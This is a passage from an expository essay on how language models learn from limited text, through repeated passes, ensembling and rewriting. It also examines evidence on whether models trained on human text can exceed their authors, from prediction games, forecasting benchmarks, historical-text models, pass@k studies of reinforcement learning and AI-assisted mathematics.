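Changing the network can also reduce the amount of data needed. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes a model that runs the final quarter of the network twice during training. A standard model of the same size needed 1.38 times as many tokens to match its loss. Using the extra computation to train a larger standard model on correspondingly more text worked about as well, so the advantage applies only when model size is fixed.

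In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) used models with 14 million to 600 million parameters to fit a formula for the value of repeated text. They found that the value of repeated or paraphrased text depends on the size of the model, the number of tokens per parameter, and how much such text the model has already seen. The benefit levelled off in every case. Their formula separates training into cases where computation, data or the model is the main constraint, and which one applies depends on the budget.

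### Diffusion models and repeated text

An ordinary language model predicts each token from the text before it, so a second pass over the data repeats the same prediction tasks. A diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random. Each pass hides different ones, so the same sentence produces many different tasks. For "The river flooded after three days of rain", the model may have to predict "rain" from "flooded" on one pass and "flooded" from "rain" on another.

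Diffusion models may benefit from more passes over the same data. Two papers from 2025 make strong claims for them in their titles: *Diffusion beats autoregressive in data-constrained settings*, by Prabhudesai and colleagues, and *Diffusion language models are super data learners*, by Ni and colleagues. Kim and colleagues include both in a group of studies that showed ways to learn more from limited data, but object that most of these studies did not use the best number of passes and that none tuned regularisation. Without that tuning, an ordinary autoregressive model may lose the comparison because it overfits early, even if better training settings would have let it keep improving.

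In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much an ordinary model could gain just from having some of its input tokens randomly hidden. The model still predicts the next token, but some of the preceding tokens are missing during part of its training. The method needs no new architecture, and the trained model takes no extra compute to run. They estimate that the method helps as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

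This suggests that some of the advantage of diffusion models comes from the variety of their training tasks, which other models can also be trained on. It doesn't show which kind would do better if researchers tuned both as carefully as possible for the same dataset. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* raises the question of how many passes a diffusion model can make over its data before it gets worse. This matters because diffusion models need more data than ordinary ones for a given computing budget.

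Xu and colleagues also found that formulas with separate terms for model size and data fit repeated training badly, while a formula in which the two interact fit much better. The rising losses of Kim and colleagues' oversized models likewise suggest that model size and data interact.

### A contest to learn the most from 100 million tokens

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a contest to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens of web text. Some tracks limit computing time to between 15 minutes and two hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The unlimited track allows 64 of these chips for a week, about 100,000 times the computation of one ordinary pass over the data.

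The organisers built their starting model with Kim and colleagues' methods and found the same pattern on different text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters beat one with 2.7 billion until they added heavy weight decay, and then the larger model did better. The table shows some records from the unlimited track's first two months.

| Date (2026) | Main change | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | one model with 2.7 billion parameters | 3.402 |
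| 27 February | average of eight models | 3.264 |
| 4 March | changes to the network's design | 3.185 |
| 7 March | each model also learns from the previous one | 3.126 |
| 19 March | larger models that repeat some layers | 3.045 |
| 31 March | 20 models, with probabilities averaged directly | 3.024 |
| 23 April | more models and several smaller changes | 3.001 |

The last record took about 350 times as much computation as the first, but computation doesn't explain all of the improvement. In the one-hour track, which began with the same model, contestants lowered the loss to 3.195 by late April. About half of the improvement in the unlimited track was therefore possible with almost no extra computing time. Contestants pick their entries by loss on the same test text, so some of the smallest improvements, of 0.002 or 0.003, may be luck, but the total fall of 0.4 is far too large to be luck.

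*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the contest's organisers, reports the lowest published loss for this setting, 2.987. Its method gets many models from a few training runs. In each run, the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls. When it is low, the model settles into a good solution and the program saves a copy. The next rise moves the model away from that solution so that it can reach a different one. After a warm-up, each new copy learns from both the text and the previous copy's predicted probabilities, which contain more information than the text does. Where the text has "The cat sat on the mat", the previous copy might also give "sofa" and "floor" reasonable probabilities, from which the new copy can learn that these words are similar.

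Finally, the method gives each copy a weight in the average, and the weights don't simply favour the copies with the lowest loss. When the team limited the average to eight copies, only two of those chosen were among the eight best individually. The other six did worse alone but correctly handled cases that the rest got wrong.

The team's comparison method, which averages eight separately trained models, reached a loss of 3.048 after 256 total passes. The new method matched that after about 56 passes, and reached 3.003 after 256 and 2.987 after 960. A single pass with one model gave 3.802. Mandal and colleagues report a 12.9-fold saving in data over nanochat, an ordinary training program. This can't be compared directly with the 5.17-fold saving from Kim and colleagues, because the standard recipe Kim's team used already included a well-chosen number of passes.

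The team fitted the weights on additional text that no copy had trained on, which is a small exception to the fixed dataset. A few hundred weights can hold only a little information about that text, and most of the improvement came from the other steps. The gains on benchmarks are less clear than the gains in loss. The average score on three tests was 66.0%, compared with 64.4% for the comparison method, and each test had a standard error of 1.0 to 1.3 points.

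Mandal and colleagues present their method as a rough approximation of Solomonoff's ideal learner, which averages over every program that fits the data and gives simpler programs more weight. The resemblance is loose, because the method averages only a few hundred similar networks and weights them by how well they predict new text. Still, Solomonoff's learner helps explain why averaging works with little data. When many explanations fit the text equally well, choosing one discards information about how uncertain the answer is.

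### When rewriting adds outside data

Another way to get more from a text is to have a model rewrite it. A paraphrase of the sentence about the flood might begin with the rain and end with the river, giving the model being trained practice at recalling the fact in the other direction. A model could also list the people and things in a document and write about how each pair is related. Kim and colleagues report that developers of the strongest open models already train on rephrased text.

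Whether this still counts as learning from a fixed dataset depends on what the rewriting model was trained on. Suppose the dataset contains only the sentence about the flood, and the rewriter was trained on the whole web. The rewriter may add that soaked ground absorbs less water, which is true but appears nowhere in the dataset. The student then learns some hydrology from the rewriter's training data. Even a rewriter that adds no facts can pass on outside knowledge through its choice of words, for example by treating two technical terms as synonyms.

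Checking each paraphrase for new facts would miss this second kind of help. A cleaner test is to train the rewriter from scratch on the same dataset. It could learn from pairs of related documents how to write one given the other, then produce new documents for the student. The only outside input would be the design of the procedure. Kim and colleagues' student and teacher of equal size meet this standard, and they improved without any instructions about what to write. Their result is therefore better evidence about the limit of a dataset than a larger gain from a rewriter trained on web data.

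Rewriting also has diminishing returns. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, the value of paraphrases levelled off as their number grew, as it did for repeated passes. One would expect this if paraphrases mainly make the facts in a text easier to learn, since a text contains only so many facts.

Pre-pretraining, in which a model trains on other material before any natural language, raises a similar question about what counts as outside data. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats it, repeated passes, and heavy regularisation with ensembling as competing ways to cope with limited data. If the extra material comes from a short program that generates artificial patterns, it adds no facts about the world. It changes which patterns the model learns most easily, so using it is closer to changing the model than to adding data.

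### How long computation can stand in for text

Kim and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 that pre-training computation grows fourfold a year and web text grows 3% a year. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* uses Common Crawl statistics to describe the web's growth as roughly linear. If so, the web's yearly percentage growth will fall as the total grows.

Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed, so a developer with four times the computation can double both. Suppose a developer has just used all available text once and keeps doubling both every year. If the supply of text grows 3% a year, training would take nearly four passes over it after two years and about 14 after four. By the formula from 2023, those 14 passes would help about as much as one pass over ten times as much unique text, so the repeated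 text would keep most of its value. After six years training would take more than 50 passes, and under the recipe that formula describes, further repetition would add almost nothing.

A better recipe delays this point. If the demand for text doubles every year, a 5.17-fold saving covers about two and a half years of growth, on top of the repetition already included in the standard recipe. The saving happens only once, although researchers may find others. The contest and Min's results both suggest that they had not found them all by 2025. The estimate assumes that savings measured on hundreds of millions of tokens would be as large on trillions. Nobody has tested the joint recipe at that scale.

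Time may become a constraint before computation does. Each update starts from the parameters the previous one produced, so updates must run one after another. Adding chips allows larger batches, but the lowest losses on repeated text came from small ones. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens could need more than 20 years of training to get close to its best loss. Larger batches become worthwhile under a deadline, though a small batch on fewer chips can still beat a large batch on more chips. The 20-year estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and datasets of at most 3 billion tokens. It also assumes about 143 tokens per parameter, while Min's experiments used at most 20.

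## What language models trained on human text can do that its authors could not

A lower loss on human text doesn't show whether a model can do anything that the people who wrote the text couldn't. To find out, researchers need to compare the model with people on a task and know where the model's ability came from. The cleanest evidence comes from models trained only to predict text. If a model has also been trained on problems with checked answers, its skill may come from the checking rather than from the text.

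### Guessing the next token

Next-token prediction is the one task these models are trained on directly. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people try it. Each player read through a passage of web text, guessing the most likely next token before seeing the real one. Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same dataset, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice hardly helped the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours. They scored between 26% and 32%.

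Language models are trained to give the real next token a high probability, not just to rank it first, so the team also estimated people's loss. People can't write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the team had them compare two at a time. If there were only two alternatives, and a player thought the real next token was twice as likely as one and four times as likely as the other, the player's probability for the real token would be 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/4), or 57%. The team drew a few alternatives for each passage from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, and weighted them to stand for the whole vocabulary. By this estimate, people had a higher loss than GPT-2 small.

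Both games were somewhat unfair to people. Tokens are often fragments of words, and the gap in accuracy shrank considerably when the team counted only whole words. Some players found the second game's scoring confusing, and people are poor at stating probabilities. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* adds that the models may have won by storing more general knowledge, and that a good predictor may still be bad at planning.

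The players were readers, whereas an author already knows what comes next, so the result is a measured example of Yudkowsky's gap between writing a text and predicting it. GPT-2 predicted text better than people even though it wrote less coherently. This is possible because a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. Much larger models have appeared since 2022, so their lead has almost certainly grown. Loss evidently doesn't level off at human skill in prediction, since even small models had already passed it. The result doesn't measure how well a model can do the things people write about.

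### Choosing the real result of an experiment

Nobody knows the result of an experiment before running it, so a good forecast can't simply repeat what some author knew. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced BrainBench, a test of such forecasts. Each question gives two versions of a recent *Journal of Neuroscience* abstract, one with the actual finding and one with an altered finding. Neuroscientists picked the version they thought was real and rated their confidence.

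The researchers calculated each version's perplexity, a number that rises with the model's loss on the text, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. In an example from *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), the real abstract has a perplexity of 1.46 and the altered one 2.17, so the model has chosen correctly, and the gap of 0.71 measures its confidence. The models beat the experts, and a model trained further on neuroscience papers did better still. Like the experts, the models were right more often when they were confident.

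This comes close to testing prediction alone, because the score depends only on the probabilities a model gives to text. It doesn't show that the models reason about the brain better than neuroscientists. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* also tested models trained on scientific text in reverse order, and they did very well too. The models may have learned regularities, such as which methods tend to go with which findings, from more papers than anyone could read. That would be a clear case of learning how outcomes depend on circumstances, as the conditional-structure view implies. But choosing between two versions is much easier than proposing the finding, and a clumsy alteration could let a reader who knew no neuroscience identify the false version.

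Models do worse on newer, more difficult tests. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tests models on discoveries published after their knowledge cut-off, the date at which their training text ends. A second model checks the answers for names of papers or systems that could only have come from later text. Models that were good at scientific reasoning were not reliably good at forecasting. *InquiTree* (2026) tested research agents, which are models that carry out investigations in several steps, on problems drawn from 30 papers. The agents did worse on papers published after their cut-offs, though some of those dates are estimates and the later papers may have been harder for other reasons. Still, a high score on BrainBench is weak evidence that a model could predict what an experiment will find.

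### Working out who wrote a text

A model also predicts text better when it can guess who is writing. Someone who mentions waiting for a tram and spending Christmas at the beach probably lives in Melbourne, and a model that infers this will better predict the place names that follow. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) found that language models could infer writers' personal attributes from their text on a scale that had not been possible before. Anonymising the text did not protect the writers, and neither did alignment, the further training meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers.

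The writers knew where they lived but probably didn't realize how much their words revealed. A patient detective could have made many of the same inferences, so the models' clearest advantage is breadth and speed. No detective has read text by people from thousands of towns and trades, as a model has. This advantage resembles the skill selection that lets a model draw on experts in every subject.

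The same ability can also keep a model's writing at the level of its prompt, as with the school essay full of mistakes. A model that knows more about authors therefore has a lower loss but does not necessarily write better.

### Evidence scattered over many documents

The conditional-structure view predicts that a model can learn something no single document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this with five tasks. It calls the ability inductive out-of-context reasoning because the evidence is spread across many training documents and absent from the prompt.

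In one task, a model learned from documents about a city they never named. Distances alone could identify such a city. For example, separate documents might give its distance as 340 kilometres from London, 260 kilometres from Brussels and 1,050 kilometres from Madrid. The first two distances leave two possible places, and the third rules out one of them. After training, the model could state that the city was Paris and use this to answer other questions, without writing out any reasoning first.

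Models trained only on the results of single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. Others trained on pairs of numbers, each an input to an unknown function and its output. From pairs such as 2 and 7, or 5 and 16, it can be inferred that the function multiplies by 3 and adds 1. These models could describe a function in words and find the input that produced a given output, such as 7 for an output of 22.

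No document contained these conclusions, and the model was trained only to predict text. This is direct evidence that a model can do more than repeat what some author wrote. The problems were easy, though, and anyone with all the documents could solve them. The model also already knew geography, so it only had to connect the clues to a city it had learned about before.

Later work suggests that the ability is unreliable when a model has to combine several facts. For example, the model in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* could recall nearly every invented fact but usually failed to combine facts from two experts unless it wrote out the middle step.

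### Models that know nothing after 1913 or 1930

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Telling a modern model to forget everything after 1911 would not test this fairly. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when it is only indirectly linked to the question. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text.

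Talkie, one of the largest language models trained only on old text, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) measured its surprisal, or how improbable a text is under the model, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise with TypewriterLM, which they trained on text up to 1913, while a modern model's surprisal stayed about the same. These curves show that later events are harder to predict from old text, though some of the rise may come from new words and names. They don't separate events that nobody could have foreseen from those that a better reader of the same text would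 have expected.

A programming test comes closer to measuring discovery. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem. Every correct program was either a single line or a small change to an example. The most interesting came from talkie, one of these models, which was shown a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet and wrote the function to decode it. It only had to change a plus sign to a minus, but doing so suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation. Models trained on the modern web did far better, as expected, since the web is full of code. Larger models trained on the old text did better than smaller ones, but the improvement with size was slow.

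None of this is close to relativity. Levine and colleagues suggest that future models might independently arrive at inventions and discoveries such as the helicopter, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation and the photocopying process patented in 1942. The present models can't show that pre-1931 text lacks the evidence for such discoveries, because they have learned so little of what the text contains. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the chat version of talkie gave the correct year and some correct details for only 34.5% of the events before its cut-off. The best version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2%. On a set of difficult school science questions, where guessing scores about 25%, talkie scored 35.6% and TypewriterLM 27.9%.

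Much of this weakness comes from the many errors that character-recognition software made when it converted scans of the old printed pages into text. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. They also trained a model with the same design and amount of computation as talkie, but on modern web text. It scored higher than talkie on standard tests, but about half of its advantage disappeared when the team removed questions that made no sense for someone living in 1930.

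The wording of a test also affects scores. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday problems from a common-sense test in 1800s prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Modern tests may therefore somewhat understate what historical models can do. Levine and colleagues expect to collect over a trillion tokens of old text, which they think would be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be a much better test of what can be inferred from old text.

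### Later text that slips in

If a model appears to rediscover something, people will suspect that it read about it. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could name the president of the United States in 1936 and the laws he had signed. The current version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, although its developers tried to filter out documents with signs of a later date.

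Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to the way libraries date their collections. A catalogue may list every volume of a journal under the year the journal began, so a volume from the 1960s can pass for one printed before 1913. The model had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 this way. Old books can also contain modern introductions and footnotes. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of GPT-1900, a smaller model for testing discovery in physics, includes some text from after 1900. Its developer has also made a version without that text.

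Luo and colleagues tried to measure leakage by asking several historical models about events after their cut-offs. Even with lenient marking, no model showed knowledge of more than 0.9% of those events. These low scores don't rule out greater leakage, because models that recall few of the events they have read about will also recall few of the leaked ones. A leaked fact could still influence an answer even if the model couldn't recall it when asked.

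Chat training can also introduce modern influences into a model trained on old text. The developers of talkie used a current Claude model to judge its answers during this stage, and one version ended up answering in lists, like a modern chatbot. Luo and colleagues restricted their model's training answers to words from an old source passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the". Versions trained only to predict text avoid this problem, but they are harder to question.

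A leaked answer can make a model appear to succeed but can hardly explain a failure, so claims that a model rediscovered something need much more checking than claims that it found nothing. The wording of the question can also give away the answer, because whoever writes it knows what the model is supposed to find. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) therefore ranks tests with a cut-off date above ordinary rediscovery, and unsolved problems above both, provided that someone records beforehand what the system knew and what people contributed.

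### New materials from old records

A more recent cut-off makes the test easier to run because developers can start with a capable model. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) asked what kind of training data best enables a model to go beyond it. Their answer depends on monofacts, facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

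The idea comes from a way of estimating how many species a survey has missed. If a naturalist has recorded 1,000 animals and 50 species turned up exactly once, the chance that the next animal belongs to an unseen species is about 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala earlier used this method to show that a well-calibrated language model must make false statements at a rate that rises with the share of monofacts, which are facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that true discoveries also come from what is not yet in the data.

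Their theory assumes that between the known facts and the endless supply of nonsense lies a frontier of plausible candidates, each with a probability of being true of at most β. The expected share of discoveries in the model's output is then at most

β (m + c),

apart from a small term for sampling error, where m is the share of monofacts and c measures how badly calibrated the model is. If m is 20%, β is one half and the model is perfectly calibrated, at most 10% of its output can be discoveries. False statements come with them. If each candidate on the frontier has an even chance of being true, the model will produce one falsehood for every discovery there.

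To test this, the team trained two open models on 10,000 entries from a database of materials. They varied the share of monofacts, which are entries whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once. The models then had to give the exact formulas of materials that entered the database between November 2024 and September 2025, after both models' cut-offs. The more monofacts in the training set, the more of these formulas the models recovered. This also held when the team kept the number of different element combinations fixed, so variety alone doesn't explain the result. A second experiment, on edits to DNA sequences, showed the same pattern.

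The relationship disappeared when the models made three or five passes over the data in a later stage of training. Extra passes helped when there were few monofacts, but a single pass was best when there were many. Repetition also worsened the models' calibration on new materials. Repeated passes usually lower loss on a fixed dataset, but these results suggest that too many can make a model worse at going beyond it.

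The task was narrower than "discovery" suggests. The models received the elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal structure with the composition removed. Given hydrogen and oxygen, for example, they would have to choose between water and hydrogen peroxide, but not decide which elements might make a useful substance. The later training stage also brought in outside knowledge through reasoning written by Claude Opus 5, although the trend was already present before that stage. The experiment did not compare the models with chemists. It is good evidence that models can infer unrecorded facts from the structure of a record, but weaker evidence that they do so better than the people who compiled it.

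### What many attempts reveal

A single answer can understate what a model is able to do. Researchers therefore often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@128 of 99.9%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to examine what reinforcement learning adds to a base model. In the training they studied, a model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, and a program rewards it when the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests. Models trained this way did better than the base models on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose into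 the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
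| 8 | 34% | 50% |
| 16 | 56% | 50% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 50% |

Training has made one solution common, but the model has lost another. Yue and colleagues think something similar happened in the real models. They found that the trained models' reasoning was already reasonably probable under the base models, and concluded that the rewards had mostly made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce. Training on a stronger model's output, by contrast, did add new ways of reasoning.

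With enough attempts, a model may get some answers right by luck, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. A base model had solved 25 school arithmetic problems that it got right less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them, at least one correct answer had sound reasoning. The same was true of five of the six such problems from a harder competition. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

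If Yue and colleagues are right, these models had already learned much more from text prediction than their first answers suggested. Two things weaken this as evidence about human text. First, someone has to pick the correct answer out of 128, and the experiments used a checker that already had it. Second, the base models were probably trained on more than human writing, since Kim and colleagues reported that developers of the strongest open models already train on text that other models have rephrased. The results also don't show transcendence, because people had written and solved all the problems.

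### When better odds amount to a new ability

How much reinforcement learning adds to a model depends on the length of the task, though critics often call it "sharpening", which suggests that it adds nothing important. Suppose a proof takes 30 steps, and the base model chooses correctly half the time at each step. It will complete the proof about once in a billion attempts, too rarely for anyone to obtain the proof by sampling, even though every step is well within its range. If rewards raise the chance of a correct choice to 90%, the model will succeed about once in 24 attempts.

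Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even tokens chosen at random would eventually produce a correct solution. The claim that a model can already solve a problem therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts. Their base models produced correct answers at 128 or 1,024 attempts, which they consider well within practical limits. But for research that takes thousands of steps, no practical number of samples would reveal what the base model could do.

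If the correct choice at each step is also the most probable one, low-temperature sampling could produce the whole proof without rewards. Rewards matter when the common choice is wrong, as with the trap in the chess position. In those cases, the checker provides information that the text did not.

Reinforcement learning also has trouble when a model succeeds only once in a billion attempts, because there will almost never be a success to reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model's abilities when the training follows a curriculum. A curriculum usually starts with easier problems, so that the model finds some solutions and can build on them as the problems get harder. Yue and colleagues had limited their conclusion to the methods of the time and had called for better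 exploration and longer training. The two positions are compatible if early methods mostly made existing solutions more likely and later ones also taught models to find solutions that the base model could not find in practice.

### Mathematics that nobody had done

By 2026, AI systems were contributing to results that no person had obtained. In July, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is that if a map built from polynomials stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. Anyone can check a counterexample by direct calculation. Uzunoglu and colleagues also mention OpenAI's construction of a flow that breaks down after a finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October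 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the model behind that result, many with proofs in the formal language Lean, and warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

If these results hold up, they show that systems which started from human text can go beyond what people know. But this applies to the finished systems, not necessarily to models trained only on human text. Yue and colleagues describe large-scale reinforcement learning with checkable rewards as the main force behind the recent progress in reasoning. In such training, as with AlphaProof, each accepted or rejected attempt gives the model information that was not in its text. A system may also make many attempts on a new problem and use programs to discard the failures. People contribute as well. For example, the mathematician Akhil Mathew had suggested the Jacobian conjecture as a problem.

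Both sides can therefore cite these results as support. Silver and Sutton held that imitation could not produce new theorems, but they expected systems that learn from experience to find them. A proponent of the conditional-structure view can reply that centuries of mathematical writing already implied the counterexample, and that the rewards mainly taught the model to search for it efficiently. Both may be partly right, because a mathematical result follows from axioms in the text, but the model found this one with the help of feedback that was not in the text.

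OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra as its new model for the hardest projects. If a newer model like this one solves more problems after training on the same mixture of text, rewards and trials, its success will be just as hard to attribute to any one of them.

A more useful experiment would compare the finished system with its own base model. Researchers could give the base model the problem and the first half of the solution, then measure how often it completes the rest. They could repeat the test with less and less of the solution to find where the success rate drops sharply. If the base model could produce a good next step at nearly every point, most of the necessary knowledge came from predicting text. If it failed at a few decisive steps however many times it tried, the rewards or the later trials probably supplied what was missing. Researchers would also need to know what text the base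 model was trained on, since other models' solutions in that text would again make the two sources hard to separate.
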